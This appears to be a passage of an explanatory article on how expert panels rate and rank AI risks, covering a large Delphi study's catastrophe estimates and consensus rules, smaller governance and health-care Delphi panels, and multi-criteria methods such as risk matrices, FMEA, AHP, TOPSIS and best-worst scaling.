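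Panelists also read the threshold differently. Comments on fraud and on cyberattacks put the catastrophic level at 20 billion dollars a year, evidently 100 billion divided by five years, and argue that the world has already passed it. The panelist who mentioned graphic designers also noted that a million software engineers each losing a 100,000-dollar salary for a year would be a catastrophe on this scale, even if most people were better off. A third panelist asked whether to count all harm involving AI or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it.

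Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens with a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm that "could kill millions". The Delphi panel gave no separate probability for mass deaths. Its one-in-five figures combine deaths, financial losses and damage to society, and some experts may have been thinking mainly of financial losses.

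### Equal averages, different dangers

The researchers calculated an average severity from each set of points by multiplying the share at each level by the level's number, from 1 to 5, and adding the results. They also reported the average share that experts gave to the catastrophic level. Two risks can have the same average severity but very different chances of catastrophe, as these invented distributions show.

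| | Negligible | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic | Average severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard A | 0 | 5 | 45 | 45 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Hazard B | 15 | 15 | 10 | 25 | 35 | 3.5 |

Hazard A is almost certain to do serious damage but unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Hazard B might do little damage, but it is seven times as likely as A to be catastrophic. A government that wants to prevent the worst outcomes should start with B, while an insurer that mostly pays for middling losses may care more about A. Averaging also gives every step on the scale the same weight, so going from 4 to 5 counts no more than going from 1 to 2, even though it can mean going from a thousand deaths to more than a million.

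Averaging across experts also hides disagreement. A panel's average is 20 percent if every expert gives a risk a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, but also if four-fifths say 5 percent and one-fifth say 80. In the second case, it would be more useful to know why the experts disagree than to know the average. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed most about catastrophic outcomes, especially for risks with no track record, such as misalignment and power centralisation. They therefore published full distributions and set no consensus threshold for severity. They did look for consensus on other questions, but their severity ranking averages the views of experts who often disagreed.

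### What the experts answered

The experts rated each risk under two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they take practical, cost-effective measures. These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual. The intervals come from bootstrapping, which recalculates each figure many times from random resamples of the panel.

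| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 7% |

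The 7 percent figure for false information comes from PPC Land, a trade news site, which appears to have read it off a chart. The other figures come from the researchers.

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030. With mitigations, five stayed above 10 percent: the three in the table, environmental harm (12 percent), and inequality and unemployment (11 percent). All 24 stayed above 5 percent.

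The panel never estimated the overall chance of a catastrophe, and MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the 18 figures to get one. A single AI-assisted cyberattack could count under several categories at once, so the total would depend on how much the risks overlap. If the risks were independent and each had a 10 percent chance, at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent likely, but if all 18 figures described the same event, the chance would be no higher than the largest of them, 21.5 percent.

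In the same press release, Neil Thompson, who directs the MIT group, said that the nuclear power and aviation industries would treat risks at this level as intolerable. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a nuclear regulator uses engineering data to estimate how likely a particular plant is to fail, and is mostly concerned with deaths and radiation. The AI panel's 10 percent is an average opinion about a broad category, which includes financial losses that some panelists thought were already occurring. The researchers describe 10 percent as a reference point for comparing risks, and add that small changes to the severity scale could move individual risks above or below it.

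Average severity fell for every risk under pragmatic mitigations, by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The estimated chance of catastrophe fell most for risks where it started high, including a drop of about ten percentage points for competitive dynamics. The researchers suggest that experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, that measures may already be under way, or that a high figure may have more room to fall. They could not tell from their data which explanations were right. They also described the scenario in a single sentence, because they feared that a specific budget would anchor people, so one expert may have pictured voluntary testing and another a binding law. One panelist objected to the term "cost-effective", arguing that nobody limits nuclear safety to what is cheap. Another noticed that their own ratings had moved by about 5 points between scenarios and wondered how much of that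 came from a preference for round numbers.

### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

The experts rated AI users and "affected stakeholders" as the most vulnerable (the latter are people affected by AI decisions even if they never use the systems). Both groups had median ratings of 4 to 5 out of 5 on nearly all the risks. Companies that develop AI got 3 to 4, since they face lawsuits and regulation more than direct harm. Companies that supply computing power and data usually got a 2.

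The pattern reversed for responsibility, with developers of general-purpose AI and governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies) scoring 4 to 5 on most risks and affected stakeholders 2 to 3. Saeri and colleagues compare this to aviation and medicines, where the public faces the danger and engineers and regulators have to prevent it. They argue that those industries close the gap with enforcement and liability, and that AI mostly lacks both.

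One panelist disagreed sharply and rated governance actors "minimally responsible", arguing that holding them responsible for AI harm is like holding judges responsible for crime. Another rated users as more responsible than developers, comparing general-purpose AI to knives. Part of the dispute comes from the survey's definition of responsibility, which combined who ought to act, who is able to, and whose conduct contributes to the harm. A regulator might score high on the first and low on the last, which a single rating cannot show. The researchers regard disagreement about responsibility as mostly a matter of values, which more evidence won't settle, and disagreement about vulnerability as mostly factual.

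Of the 14 sectors, information (which includes publishing, broadcasting and telecommunications), national security and finance were rated the most vulnerable. Accommodation and food services ranked low, but the sector's full name on the form ended with "and Other Services", and its definition included civic and religious organisations. One panelist therefore rated it much higher, citing the 2022 hack of the International Committee of the Red Cross, which exposed data on more than 515,000 vulnerable people. An expert thinking only of hotels and restaurants would have had no reason to rate it that high.

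For these two questions the researchers did set a consensus threshold, but they state it in two ways. In their methods section, at least 90 percent of ratings must be within one point of the median and more than 60 percent must be on the median itself. In their supplement, the second figure is more than 50 percent. If 100 experts rate a group's vulnerability and 55 choose 5, 37 choose 4 and 8 choose 3, the median is 5 and 92 percent of ratings are within one point of it. This counts as consensus under the supplement's rule but not under the one in the methods section.

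Experts agreed far more at the extremes. They reached consensus on 81 percent of the combinations of group and risk with a median of "extremely vulnerable", against 14 percent of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Some of that difference may come from the consensus rule. A median of 5 requires more than half of the experts to have chosen 5, which automatically meets the 50 percent condition, whereas a median of 3 can occur when far fewer experts chose 3.

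### How firm the order is

The order within the top five risks is almost uninformative. The gap in average severity between first and fifth place is 0.05 points, which is how much one expert's rating would change if they moved 5 of their 100 points up one level. Three risks tie for first place to two decimals, and the intervals around the five catastrophe figures all overlap. Many of the same people rated several of the five, so a direct comparison of their answers might still reveal a difference in how dangerous they think the risks are.

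The choice of measure affects the ranking more. The study also asked panelists to choose, from all 24 risks, up to three that most concerned them over the next five years. This table compares the three rankings.

| Average severity | Chance of catastrophe | Top concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities (3.49) | Dangerous capabilities (21.5%) | Weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) |
| Competitive dynamics (3.49) | Weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%) | Power centralisation (23.5%) |
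| Weapons and cyberattacks (3.49) | Power centralisation (18.0%) | Disinformation, surveillance and influence (22.1%) |
| Power centralisation (3.47) | Misalignment, environmental harm and competitive dynamics (each about 17%) | Loss of consensus reality (21.6%) |
| False information (3.44) | | Dangerous capabilities (21.6%) |

The misalignment figure is calculated from the researchers' report that it fell by 8 points to 9 percent with mitigations. The environmental harm figure comes from PPC Land.

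Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralisation are near the top of all three columns and among the five risks that stay above 10 percent with mitigations. This is the study's firmest result, although dangerous capabilities overlaps with weapons and cyberattacks, so panelists may have rated both highly with the same disasters in mind. False information has the least certain place in the top five. It ranks fifth by average severity, but at least seven other risks have a higher chance of catastrophe, including governance failure at 14 percent. Some panelists may also have rated it for harms that belong under other risks. Its definition covers AI systems that inadvertently spread falsehoods, but one comment supporting a high rating was about scammers.

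Accounts of the study rank the risks differently. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) lists the top priorities as cyberattacks, weapons development, competitive pressures and governance failure, which matches none of the three columns. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Delphi findings*, the project's chart page, sorts risks by the chance of catastrophe and lets visitors switch to average severity. Axios presented the five risks with the highest average severity as those with the most potential for catastrophe, so its list included the risk of false information.

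According to the supplement, all 272 experts saw the full list and chose their top concerns from it. But the published percentages don't fit 272 answers. Dangerous capabilities is listed at 21.6 percent, while 58 people would be 21.3 percent and 59 would be 21.7. All five figures do fit 213 answers, which is almost exactly the number of people who finished the study. If 213 is the right total, 57 people chose weapons and cyberattacks and 46 chose dangerous capabilities, and a gap of eleven people could easily be chance. The choices were also spread widely, with even the most common concern missing from nearly three-quarters of the lists.

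Overreliance and unsafe use ranked 8th as a concern but 20th by severity. One panelist who chose it described a slow loss of human judgment that is very hard to reverse once institutions depend on AI. A five-year horizon understates this kind of harm. The twelve-place drop may also exaggerate the difference, because the average ratings are so close together that a few tenths of a point can move a risk many places.

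A more serious problem is that different people rated each risk. Lack of transparency had 163 raters, dangerous capabilities 120, power centralisation 80, competitive dynamics 68 and environmental harm only 34. If two risks are equally severe but the specialists in one tend to score everything half a point higher, their risk will come out half a point ahead, which is ten times the gap between first and fifth place. The researchers acknowledge that people may be especially worried about their own fields, but they kept the rule because they thought that telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that generalists lack. A partial remedy is to compare any two risks using only the people who rated both, which anyone could try because the data are public.

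### Whom the panel left out

People who answer surveys about AI risk are probably more worried about it than other AI experts, as the researchers acknowledge. Referrals between colleagues and the public nomination form probably increased this bias, because both favour people who already care about the subject. The size of the effect is unknown because the 663 traceable invitees who did not complete the survey left no ratings to compare.

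The researchers also concede that practised forecasters, who usually give extreme outcomes lower odds, might be better calibrated. They say their results are within an order of magnitude of estimates on forecasting sites, but this is weak support, since a panel's estimates could be ten times too high and still fall within that range. They found it hard to compare their results with those of forecasting tournaments, which used a much stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths.

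Of the 211 panelists who gave their region, 79 percent were from North America or Europe, three were from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two were from Africa. This imbalance could matter most for risks such as power centralisation and inequality, to which one panelist argued that poorer countries are the most exposed. Men made up 68 percent, and the researchers point out that such a gender imbalance is common in the field, with men making up 90 percent of respondents in some surveys. The researchers tried to recruit widely and don't claim that the panel is representative.

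Only nine of the 227 experts who named a type of employer worked for a frontier AI company, one of the few that build the most advanced models. Twelve worked in government, and 156 at universities or other research organisations. Staff at frontier companies know about models and safety incidents that outsiders have not seen, but they also have a commercial interest in how the public ranks the risks. Because the panel included so few of them, it mostly reflects the views of people outside these companies.

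Many of the study's co-authors were also panelists. Burnham counts 188 co-authors, five of whom ran the study. Two co-authors work for Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which paid for the research and reviewed its design. The researchers report that the bank had no influence on the data or the analysis, and that no author with a competing interest worked on the study's design or analysis. They add that some co-authors who served as panelists may hold jobs with a commercial or policy interest in AI. Panelists rated anonymously, so a co-author had no personal score to defend. Still, having many expert co-authors does not replace outside review, and most of the detailed objections to the severity scale come from the panel's own comments. The researchers selected three to five comments to publish for each risk, so these show what some experts thought but not how many agreed.

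Panelists rated how bad each risk is, but not how easily it could be reduced. A regulator with a fixed budget might do more good by addressing the tenth-ranked risk than the first if the tenth has a cheap fix. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and suggest a separate Delphi study to rate how well possible measures would work.

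## Delphi panels on AI governance and ethics

In the 272-expert study, participants judged how bad each AI risk is. Smaller Delphi panels have considered what governments, companies and hospitals should do about the risks. People can accept the same facts and still disagree on such questions. Murray Turoff, an analyst in the US president's executive office, designed the policy Delphi for this kind of question. He introduced it in 1969 and published the design in 1970.

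### Looking for opposing views

A policy Delphi is designed to bring out disagreement because, as Turoff (1975) wrote in *The Policy Delphi*, on a policy issue "there are no experts, only informed advocates and referees". The panel's job is to give a decision-maker every option and the evidence for it, but the decision-maker still has to decide.

Panelists first define the issue and list the options. They take a position on each option, give their reasons, rate one another's arguments and then judge the options again. In theory this would take five rounds, but most organisers used three or four by preparing the obvious issues and options themselves.

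Turoff used four scales. Panelists rate how desirable and feasible each option is, how important each argument is, and how confident they are that it is sound. An expert might reject the argument that AI regulation drives companies abroad but still rate it as important because ministers believe it. The scales have no neutral midpoint because Turoff wanted panelists to take a side, but they can always answer "no judgment".

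Schneider, a planner, suggested finding the options that divide a panel by adding up the gaps between the average ratings of every pair of subgroups. If officials give a licensing scheme for AI models an average of 4, academics 3.5 and company staff 1.5, the gaps are 0.5, 2.5 and 2, so the scheme scores 5. An option that averages 3 in all three groups scores zero, even though both options have the same overall average if the groups are the same size.

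Some of Turoff's panels began in agreement and ended in disagreement. He thought this could be useful, because the members had learned that the issue was more complicated than it looked. He also noticed that people with strong views tend to assume in the second round that their opponents have misunderstood the problem, and start to argue carefully only in the third, after their opponents have replied.

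### A European panel on AI governance

In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) report what they believe is the first policy Delphi on the governance of AI itself. They invited 203 specialists in April 2024, and 29 took part. Twenty-two answered the first questionnaire and 19 the second, but only 12 answered both. Nearly all were academics, EU policymakers or staff of think tanks and other non-profit groups. Two participants in the first round and one in the second came from industry.

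The researchers left out a central part of the Delphi method. They referred only to general findings from the first round and did not ask panelists to reconsider their answers, because they wanted to collect policy options and had too much first-round material to send back. They also let new people join for the second round. The study is therefore closer to two linked surveys than to an ordinary Delphi, and it ended before the stage at which Turoff saw opponents take each other seriously.

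One question asked panelists to choose up to three of eight risks as the most prominent for democratic societies. Of 22 panelists, 12 (55 percent) chose concentration of power in AI companies, 10 (45 percent) chose disinformation, 9 (41 percent) chose discrimination, and 7 (32 percent) chose unemployment and inequality. The erosion of citizens' knowledge also got 7 votes, but the researchers omit it from their summary of the top concerns. Privacy and the safety of advanced AI systems got 5 votes each.

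These shares are high compared with those in the 272-expert study, where 23.5 percent chose power centralisation as a top concern, but that panel chose from 24 risks instead of eight. Someone picking three risks at random would include any particular one 37.5 percent of the time from a list of eight and 12.5 percent of the time from a list of 24. The European panel chose concentration of power about one and a half times as often as chance would predict, and the larger panel chose it almost twice as often. Unemployment and inequality were chosen slightly less often than chance would predict. The question's wording also favoured risks with an obvious link to democracy.

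### The gap between desirable and probable

The panel rated statements about the future from 1 to 5, once for how desirable they were and once for how probable.

| Statement | Average desirability | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Strong global AI governance exists by the end of the decade | 4.38 | 2.91 |
| The EU sets up citizen panels or similar bodies on AI | 4.14 | 2.82 |
| The EU's AI Office becomes a powerful enforcer within five years | 3.91 | 3.23 |
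| Governments severely restrict larger AI models for safety reasons | 3.33 | 2.68 |
| AI develops too fast for governments to keep up | 1.67 | 4.18 |

On global governance, 86 percent called the outcome desirable or very desirable, and 28 percent thought it likely or very likely. Ojanen and colleagues attribute this pessimism to the pace of the technology and to talk of an "AI race", which makes the preferred policies look like a way of losing. The pessimism also affects risk rankings, because experts who expect governments to fall behind will think many AI harms more likely. Their ratings of those harms therefore include a forecast about politics. Saeri and colleagues tried to separate the harm from the forecast by asking about severity with and without new measures.

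Turoff expected panels to find many options desirable but unfeasible, and thought these options usually produced the best discussion and sometimes led to new ones. Ojanen's panel had little chance to discuss the gap between desirability and feasibility because the second round turned to specific EU policies.

### Why the researchers dropped ranking questions

The first round also asked panelists to rank issues. Several said this was difficult because they considered many of the options equally important, so the second round used only ratings. The panel's ranking of five priorities for AI governance is consistent with this difficulty. Average ranks ran from 2.81 for transparency and fairness to 3.14 for citizen participation, and random ordering would have given each priority an average of about 3. Although citizen participation ranked last, panelists praised it in their comments and rated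 new forms of it as highly desirable.

The researchers had to discard another question because some panelists took a rating scale for a ranking and used each number only once.

The second-round ratings covered different options and separated them more clearly. Two-thirds of the panel rated having enough resources for enforcement "very important" for keeping EU rules on AI up to date, and this option averaged 4.44. Regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under a regulator's supervision, had the lowest average, at 3.39.

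### An earlier panel on AI ethics

Stahl, Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence*, found a similar gap between desirable and probable measures. They ran their study between October 2019 and October 2020, about two years before ChatGPT appeared. They approached 231 experts, most of them European, and got 41, 26 and 43 usable answers in the three rounds.

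In the first round, panelists answered open questions. They named lack of transparency 19 times, bias and lack of privacy 17 times each, concentration of power 5 times, and the "awakening" of AI twice. The two studies do not establish that experts grew more worried about powerful companies between 2019 and 2024, because the panels were made up of different people and Ojanen's team put concentration of power on the list it gave panelists.

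In the second round, the panel rated each issue from 1 to 5 for reach (how many people it affects), significance and public attention. Misuse of data scored highest for reach, bias for significance and job losses for attention. None of these criteria measures how likely the harm is, so the study ranked ethical issues rather than risks in the usual sense. Panelists thought every issue except job losses and the awakening of AI got less attention than it deserved.

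In the same round, panelists rated 52 possible remedies, which averaged 3.99 for desirability, 3.62 for feasibility and 3.21 for probability. The 15 remedies with the highest average across the three scores went into the third round, where each panelist chose up to three for immediate action. Methods for testing AI systems got 16 votes, project guidelines and toolkits 13, and dialogue with stakeholders 10. According to SHERPA, the EU-funded project behind the study, panelists explained their choices mostly in terms of public awareness, transparency and clearer requirements, without explicitly mentioning accountability or the prevention of harm.

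No legislative option reached the last 15, which surprised Stahl and colleagues because several governments were working on AI laws. The averaging of desirability, feasibility and probability scores may be partly responsible. Suppose panelists give a binding law 5 for desirability, 3 for feasibility and 2 for probability, and give a voluntary code that companies already have 3, 5 and 5. The code averages 4.3 and the law 3.3, although the panel would much rather have the law. Including probability in the average favors remedies that are likely to happen anyway, which is a poor reason to put them on a list for immediate action.

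The researchers did not get the consensus they had hoped for. Even panelists who chose the same remedy disagreed about who should carry it out. For testing, their answers ranged from "Europe" to "industries". Stahl and colleagues suggest that "AI" is too broad a term and that its problems are too entangled to rank separately. They may be right, but the study's design also made consensus unlikely. Each round asked a new question, so nobody rated the same item again after seeing the group's answers. Also, at least 17 of the 43 people in the last round had not given usable answers in the round before.

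### Panels in health care

Several recent Delphi studies focus on AI in medicine. In *Responsible artificial intelligence in public health*, experts in mid-2024 first described opportunities, risks, principles and necessary actions in their own words. In the second round they picked the three most important items of each kind, and the researchers combined the picks into weighted rankings. The researchers set no consensus threshold and stopped after two rounds because no expert objected to the results. This is a weak test of agreement, since an expert who would have ranked the top risk third has little reason to object.

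*Ethical integration of patient-reported outcomes and digital biomarkers in AI healthcare models* covers AI that uses patients' own accounts of their health and measurements from digital devices. Its panel completed two rounds between January and March 2025. A recommendation passed if at least 80 percent of panelists rated it 4 or 5 out of 5. Fifty-five passed, including consent that patients can update, continuous checks on the models, regular impact assessments and human oversight. The threshold gives little guidance to a hospital that can afford only five of them. The researchers also reworded unclear items between rounds, so some ratings may have changed because of the new wording. Turoff had found that votes on policy are very sensitive to wording and advised treating a reworded item as a new one.

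*Advancing Toward P6 Medicine* used 30 experts in three groups of ten to study AI in internal medicine. The first group chose statements. The second accepted, rejected or changed them, and the third analysed those that the second had rejected or replaced. Experts scored each statement from −10 to +10 for value and for risk, and the researchers used the medians to judge consensus. But a median can hide disagreement, since five scores of −8 and five of +10 give a median of +1.

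### How strict the thresholds are

Even when researchers state their consensus threshold, the percentages alone don't show how strict it is. *A Chinese Expert Consensus on the Artificial Intelligence Proficiency of Medical Students*, which asked 32 experts about AI skills in two rounds, kept items with an average rating of at least 4 out of 5 and a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) below 0.25. Ojanen and colleagues added the shares of the two most popular neighbouring answers on a five-point scale and called a total above 60 percent low consensus, above 70 medium and above 80 high.

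The table applies four of these rules to two invented hazards. Of 100 experts rating how serious hazard A is, 45 choose 5, 37 choose 4, 10 choose 3, 5 choose 2 and 3 choose 1. For hazard B, 15 choose 4, 70 choose 3 and 15 choose 2.

| Rule | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Patient-data study: at least 80% choose 4 or 5 | Consensus (82%) | No consensus (15%) |
| Chinese study: average of at least 4, variation below 0.25 | Consensus (4.16 and 0.24) | No consensus (average 3) |
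| Ojanen and colleagues: two neighbouring answers | High consensus (82%) | High consensus (85%) |
| Saeri and colleagues: at least 90% within one point of the median, over 60% on it | No consensus (37% on it) | Consensus (70% on it) |

The experts agree more closely about hazard B, but two of the rules reject it because it is only moderately serious. Those rules measure approval, which suits a study that has to select recommendations, but in a risk ranking they would hide any agreement that a hazard is minor. Saeri and colleagues call their own rule conservative, and it is the only one of the four that rejects hazard A.

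Combining neighbouring answers can also make a panel look more decided than it is. Ojanen and colleagues report high consensus that severe restrictions on large AI models were "neutral to unlikely". Half of the panellists counted in that consensus, 41 percent of the whole panel, had chosen the neutral answer. On Turoff's scales, they would have had to choose a side or decline to judge.

Other researchers use looser rules but add safeguards. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools in Medical Research (GAMER)*, a plan for a reporting guideline, accepts an item if its median rating is 6 or 7 out of 7, so only about half the panel needs to rate it that highly. However, the item can go back for discussion if panelists write substantial objections.

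### What a small panel can show

A small panel can bring out arguments that ratings don't show, because a single panelist is enough to raise one. Ojanen's panelists rated AI's risk over the next two decades similarly, but their comments showed that some worried about social harms in the near future and others about threats to human survival. Some thought the EU's AI Act too broad and ambiguous, while others thought its breadth would help it last. One panelist called talk of AI safety partly reductive but also saw it as a framework that could make international cooperation possible.

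The order of the risks is much less certain. Each member of a 22-person panel accounts for 4.5 percentage points, and concentration of power received only two more votes than disinformation. Even if the 22 had been a random sample of European specialists, the share of all such specialists who would choose concentration of power could plausibly be from 35 to 73 percent, and the share for disinformation from 27 to 65 percent. Stahl and colleagues, with 26 people in their rating round, found that many items differed by less than the margin of error, so they reported groups of items rather than an exact ranking, which they considered statistically unsupported.

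A small panel also misses arguments if the organisers recruit too narrowly. Four-fifths of Ojanen's second-round panel rejected continued reliance on industry self-regulation, but only one of them came from industry. The researchers acknowledge that the panel's makeup may have increased its faith in formal regulation. Turoff advised organisers to cover every side of an issue and add a couple of devil's advocates, people who "always manage to come up with the unexpected".

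## Scoring AI risks on several criteria

When experts rate AI risks on more than one criterion, the organisers have to combine the ratings before they can rank the risks. Multi-criteria methods do this with explicit weights or rules, and a different rule can change the ranking even if the ratings stay the same. The scores below are invented and run from 1 to 5, and higher scores raise a hazard's rank.

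| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Difficulty of mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-clone fraud | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Help with biological weapons | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Biased hiring | 4 | 3 | 2 |

### Multiplying the scores

The simplest rule multiplies likelihood by severity. Biased hiring comes first with 12, followed by fraud with 10 and weapons with 5.

When several experts score a hazard, the result can change depending on whether the organisers multiply or average first. If one expert gives a hazard 5 for likelihood and 1 for severity, and another gives it 1 and 5, both products are 5, and so is their average. Averaging the scores before multiplying gives 3 × 3 = 9, which is higher than either expert's product.

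Many organisations plot likelihood against severity in a risk matrix, a grid with cells coloured from green to red. Surveys can supply the ratings. For example, *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked 120 AI experts and 400 US voters about the likelihood and impact of 18 scenarios. A matrix is easy to read, but it gives every risk in a cell the same colour, even when their expected losses are very different. If a cell covers likelihoods of 10 to 50 percent and losses of 1 million to 100 million dollars, an 11 percent chance of losing 2 million dollars (an expected loss of 220,000 dollars) gets the same colour as a 49 percent chance of losing 99 million dollars (an expected loss of 48.5 million dollars).

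*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) makes a more basic objection, that multiplying ordinal scores has no defined meaning. The numbers show only the order of the levels, so a 4 is higher than a 2 but not necessarily twice as much. In the invented example, suppose each step on either scale means a tenfold increase, so that likelihood runs from one in 10,000 to certainty and severity from a loss of 1 million dollars to 10 billion. Fraud and hiring then have the same expected loss, 10 million dollars, and weapons have 1 million. If each step in severity means a hundredfold increase instead, weapons come first with 10 billion, ahead of hiring with 1 billion and fraud with 100 million. Real scales, including the one that Saeri and colleagues used, often have less regular steps than these.

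One answer is to use scales on which each step multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor, and then add the scores. The scores are then logarithms, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying the quantities. The car industry's Hazard and Risk Analysis adds its scores this way. In the example, fraud and hiring would tie at 7 and weapons would get 6, which matches the order of the expected losses when each step is a tenfold increase.

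### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers often multiply three scores instead of two, as in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). The US military introduced this method in the 1940s, according to *Comparision of Traditional and Fuzzy Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2022). A team lists the ways a system can fail and scores each one from 1 to 10 for how often it occurs, how severe it is and how likely it is to go undetected. The product is the risk priority number, which can reach 1,000. If difficulty of mitigation replaces detection in the invented example, fraud comes first with 30, hiring second with 24 and weapons last with 20.

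Very different failures can get the same number when their scores are multiplied. A failure that scores 2 for occurrence, 10 for severity and 3 for detection gets 60, and so does one that scores 10, 2 and 3, although the first is rare and severe and the second is frequent and minor.

*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) applied the method to medical AI, for example to a system that misses tumours in a scan that no physician reviews. A failure rate below 0.01 percent gets the lowest occurrence score, 1, and a rate above 5 percent gets the highest, 10. The rates differ at least 500-fold, but the scores differ only tenfold. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), on radiotherapy, calls two of its three scales "highly non-linear" but still multiplies the scores for consistency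 and convenience. That is reasonable for a hospital comparing this year's assessment with last year's, but consistency is a weaker reason to use the formula on AI hazards, which have no earlier assessments to match.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* also questions why a hazard should count as less severe because people can detect it. One possible reason is that an undetected failure goes on doing harm, so detection affects the total damage. In that case, detection is already part of the severity or the likelihood, and the formula may count it twice.

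### Weighted sums and the analytic hierarchy process

A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. With weights of 0.5 for likelihood, 0.3 for severity and 0.2 for difficulty, fraud gets 2.5 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 3.7, hiring gets 3.3 and weapons get 2.8. Someone has to justify those weights, and few people can say directly whether severity should get 0.3 or 0.4.

The analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty set out in 1980, derives the weights from simpler questions. *Assessing Financial Statement Risks among MCDM Techniques* (2025) describes a hierarchy with the goal at the top, the criteria below it and the options at the bottom. Experts compare the criteria two at a time on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). For example, an expert might say that severity is 3 times as important as likelihood and 5 times as important as difficulty,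 and that likelihood is twice as important as difficulty. The reverse comparisons are the reciprocals.

| | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty | Cube root of the row's product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.466 | 0.65 |
| Likelihood | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.874 | 0.23 |
| Difficulty | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.464 | 0.12 |

Each weight is the row's cube root divided by the sum of the three cube roots, 3.804. With these weights, weapons come first with 3.96, hiring second with 3.11 and fraud last with 2.81. The weighted sum with the earlier weights gave the opposite order.

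The expert's answers are slightly inconsistent. If severity is 3 times as important as likelihood, and likelihood is twice as important as difficulty, then severity should be 6 times as important as difficulty, but the expert said 5. The consistency ratio measures how serious such mismatches are. Multiplying the severity row by the unrounded weights and dividing the result by severity's own weight gives about 3.004, while a perfectly consistent table with three criteria gives exactly 3. The consistency index is the excess over 3 divided by the number of criteria minus one, or 0.004 / 2 = 0.002. Dividing this by 0.58, the average index for three-criterion tables filled in at random, gives a consistency ratio of about 0.003, well below the usual limit of 0.10. An expert who reversed the middle answer, making difficulty 5 times as important as severity, would be ranking severity above likelihood,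 likelihood above difficulty, and difficulty above severity, and would get a ratio of about 1.2.

Some researchers exclude experts who fail the consistency test. *Risk mapping of peste des petits ruminants virus spread in nine countries*, a study of a livestock disease, excluded experts with a ratio of 0.14 or more. This meant discarding all their answers, because the ratio applies to the whole table. Other researchers ask experts to change their answers, and *Risk identification method for automotive styling design tasks* criticizes the repeated adjusting and re-checking needed before a table passes. An expert who changes answers to pass may end up with weights that reflect the test more than their opinion. The ratio also doesn't measure accuracy, since an expert who consistently gives almost all the weight to the wrong criterion will pass.

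### Distance from an ideal, and choosing extremes

Hwang and Yoon developed TOPSIS, a method for ranking options, in 1981. *Strategic Motivators for Ethical AI System Development* (2025), which used a version of it to rank reasons for building AI ethically, explains that the best option is close to a positive ideal and far from a negative one. When the options are hazards, the positive ideal is an imaginary hazard with the highest score on the list for every criterion.

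The calculation divides each score by the square root of the sum of squares in its column, multiplies the result by that column's weight, and measures each hazard's straight-line distance to the top and bottom extremes. A hazard's final score is its distance from the bottom extreme divided by the sum of the two distances, so it lies between 0 and 1. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, fraud scores 0.67, hiring 0.62 and weapons 0.35, the same order that the weighted sum gives.

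Variants of TOPSIS can rank the same risks differently. *Assessing Climate Transition Risks in the Colombian Processed Food Sector* (2024) ranked business risks with ordinary TOPSIS and with a "fuzzy" version, which replaces each exact score with a range of values to reflect vague judgments. The ordinary version put a regulatory risk first, and the fuzzy version a market risk. With no known correct order to check against, the researchers kept the ordinary version because it agreed better with their other methods and with the experts' individual answers.

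In best-worst scaling, respondents see a few items at a time and pick the most and least important instead of scoring each one. An item's score is the number of times it was picked as most important minus the number of times it was picked as least important, divided by the number of times it appeared. If weapons appear six times and an expert picks them as most important four times and least important once, they score 0.5. Comparing every pair among the 24 risks in the 272-expert study would take 276 questions, so choosing from small sets saves a lot of work.

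Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026), in *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, compared the two methods using ten life values, such as security and achievement. Participants either dragged all ten into order or picked the top and bottom values from each of 11 sets of five or six. Each value appeared in six sets, and each pair of values appeared together in three. About 350 people took part in three experiments, and each answered twice, minutes apart. The two methods gave broadly similar orders, but best-worst answers were more stable. Best-worst scores also separated the middling items better, which is useful because people often have no strong view about the middle of a list. Stable answers can still be wrong, and the scores are relative, so one hazard would come out on top even if every hazard on the list were trivial.

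The similarly named best-worst method sets weights for the criteria. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026), which scores how reliable language models are for financial work, suggests it as a lighter alternative to AHP. An expert picks the best and worst criteria, then compares them with each other and with the rest. For seven criteria, this takes 11 comparisons, against 21 for AHP.

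### Studies of AI risks

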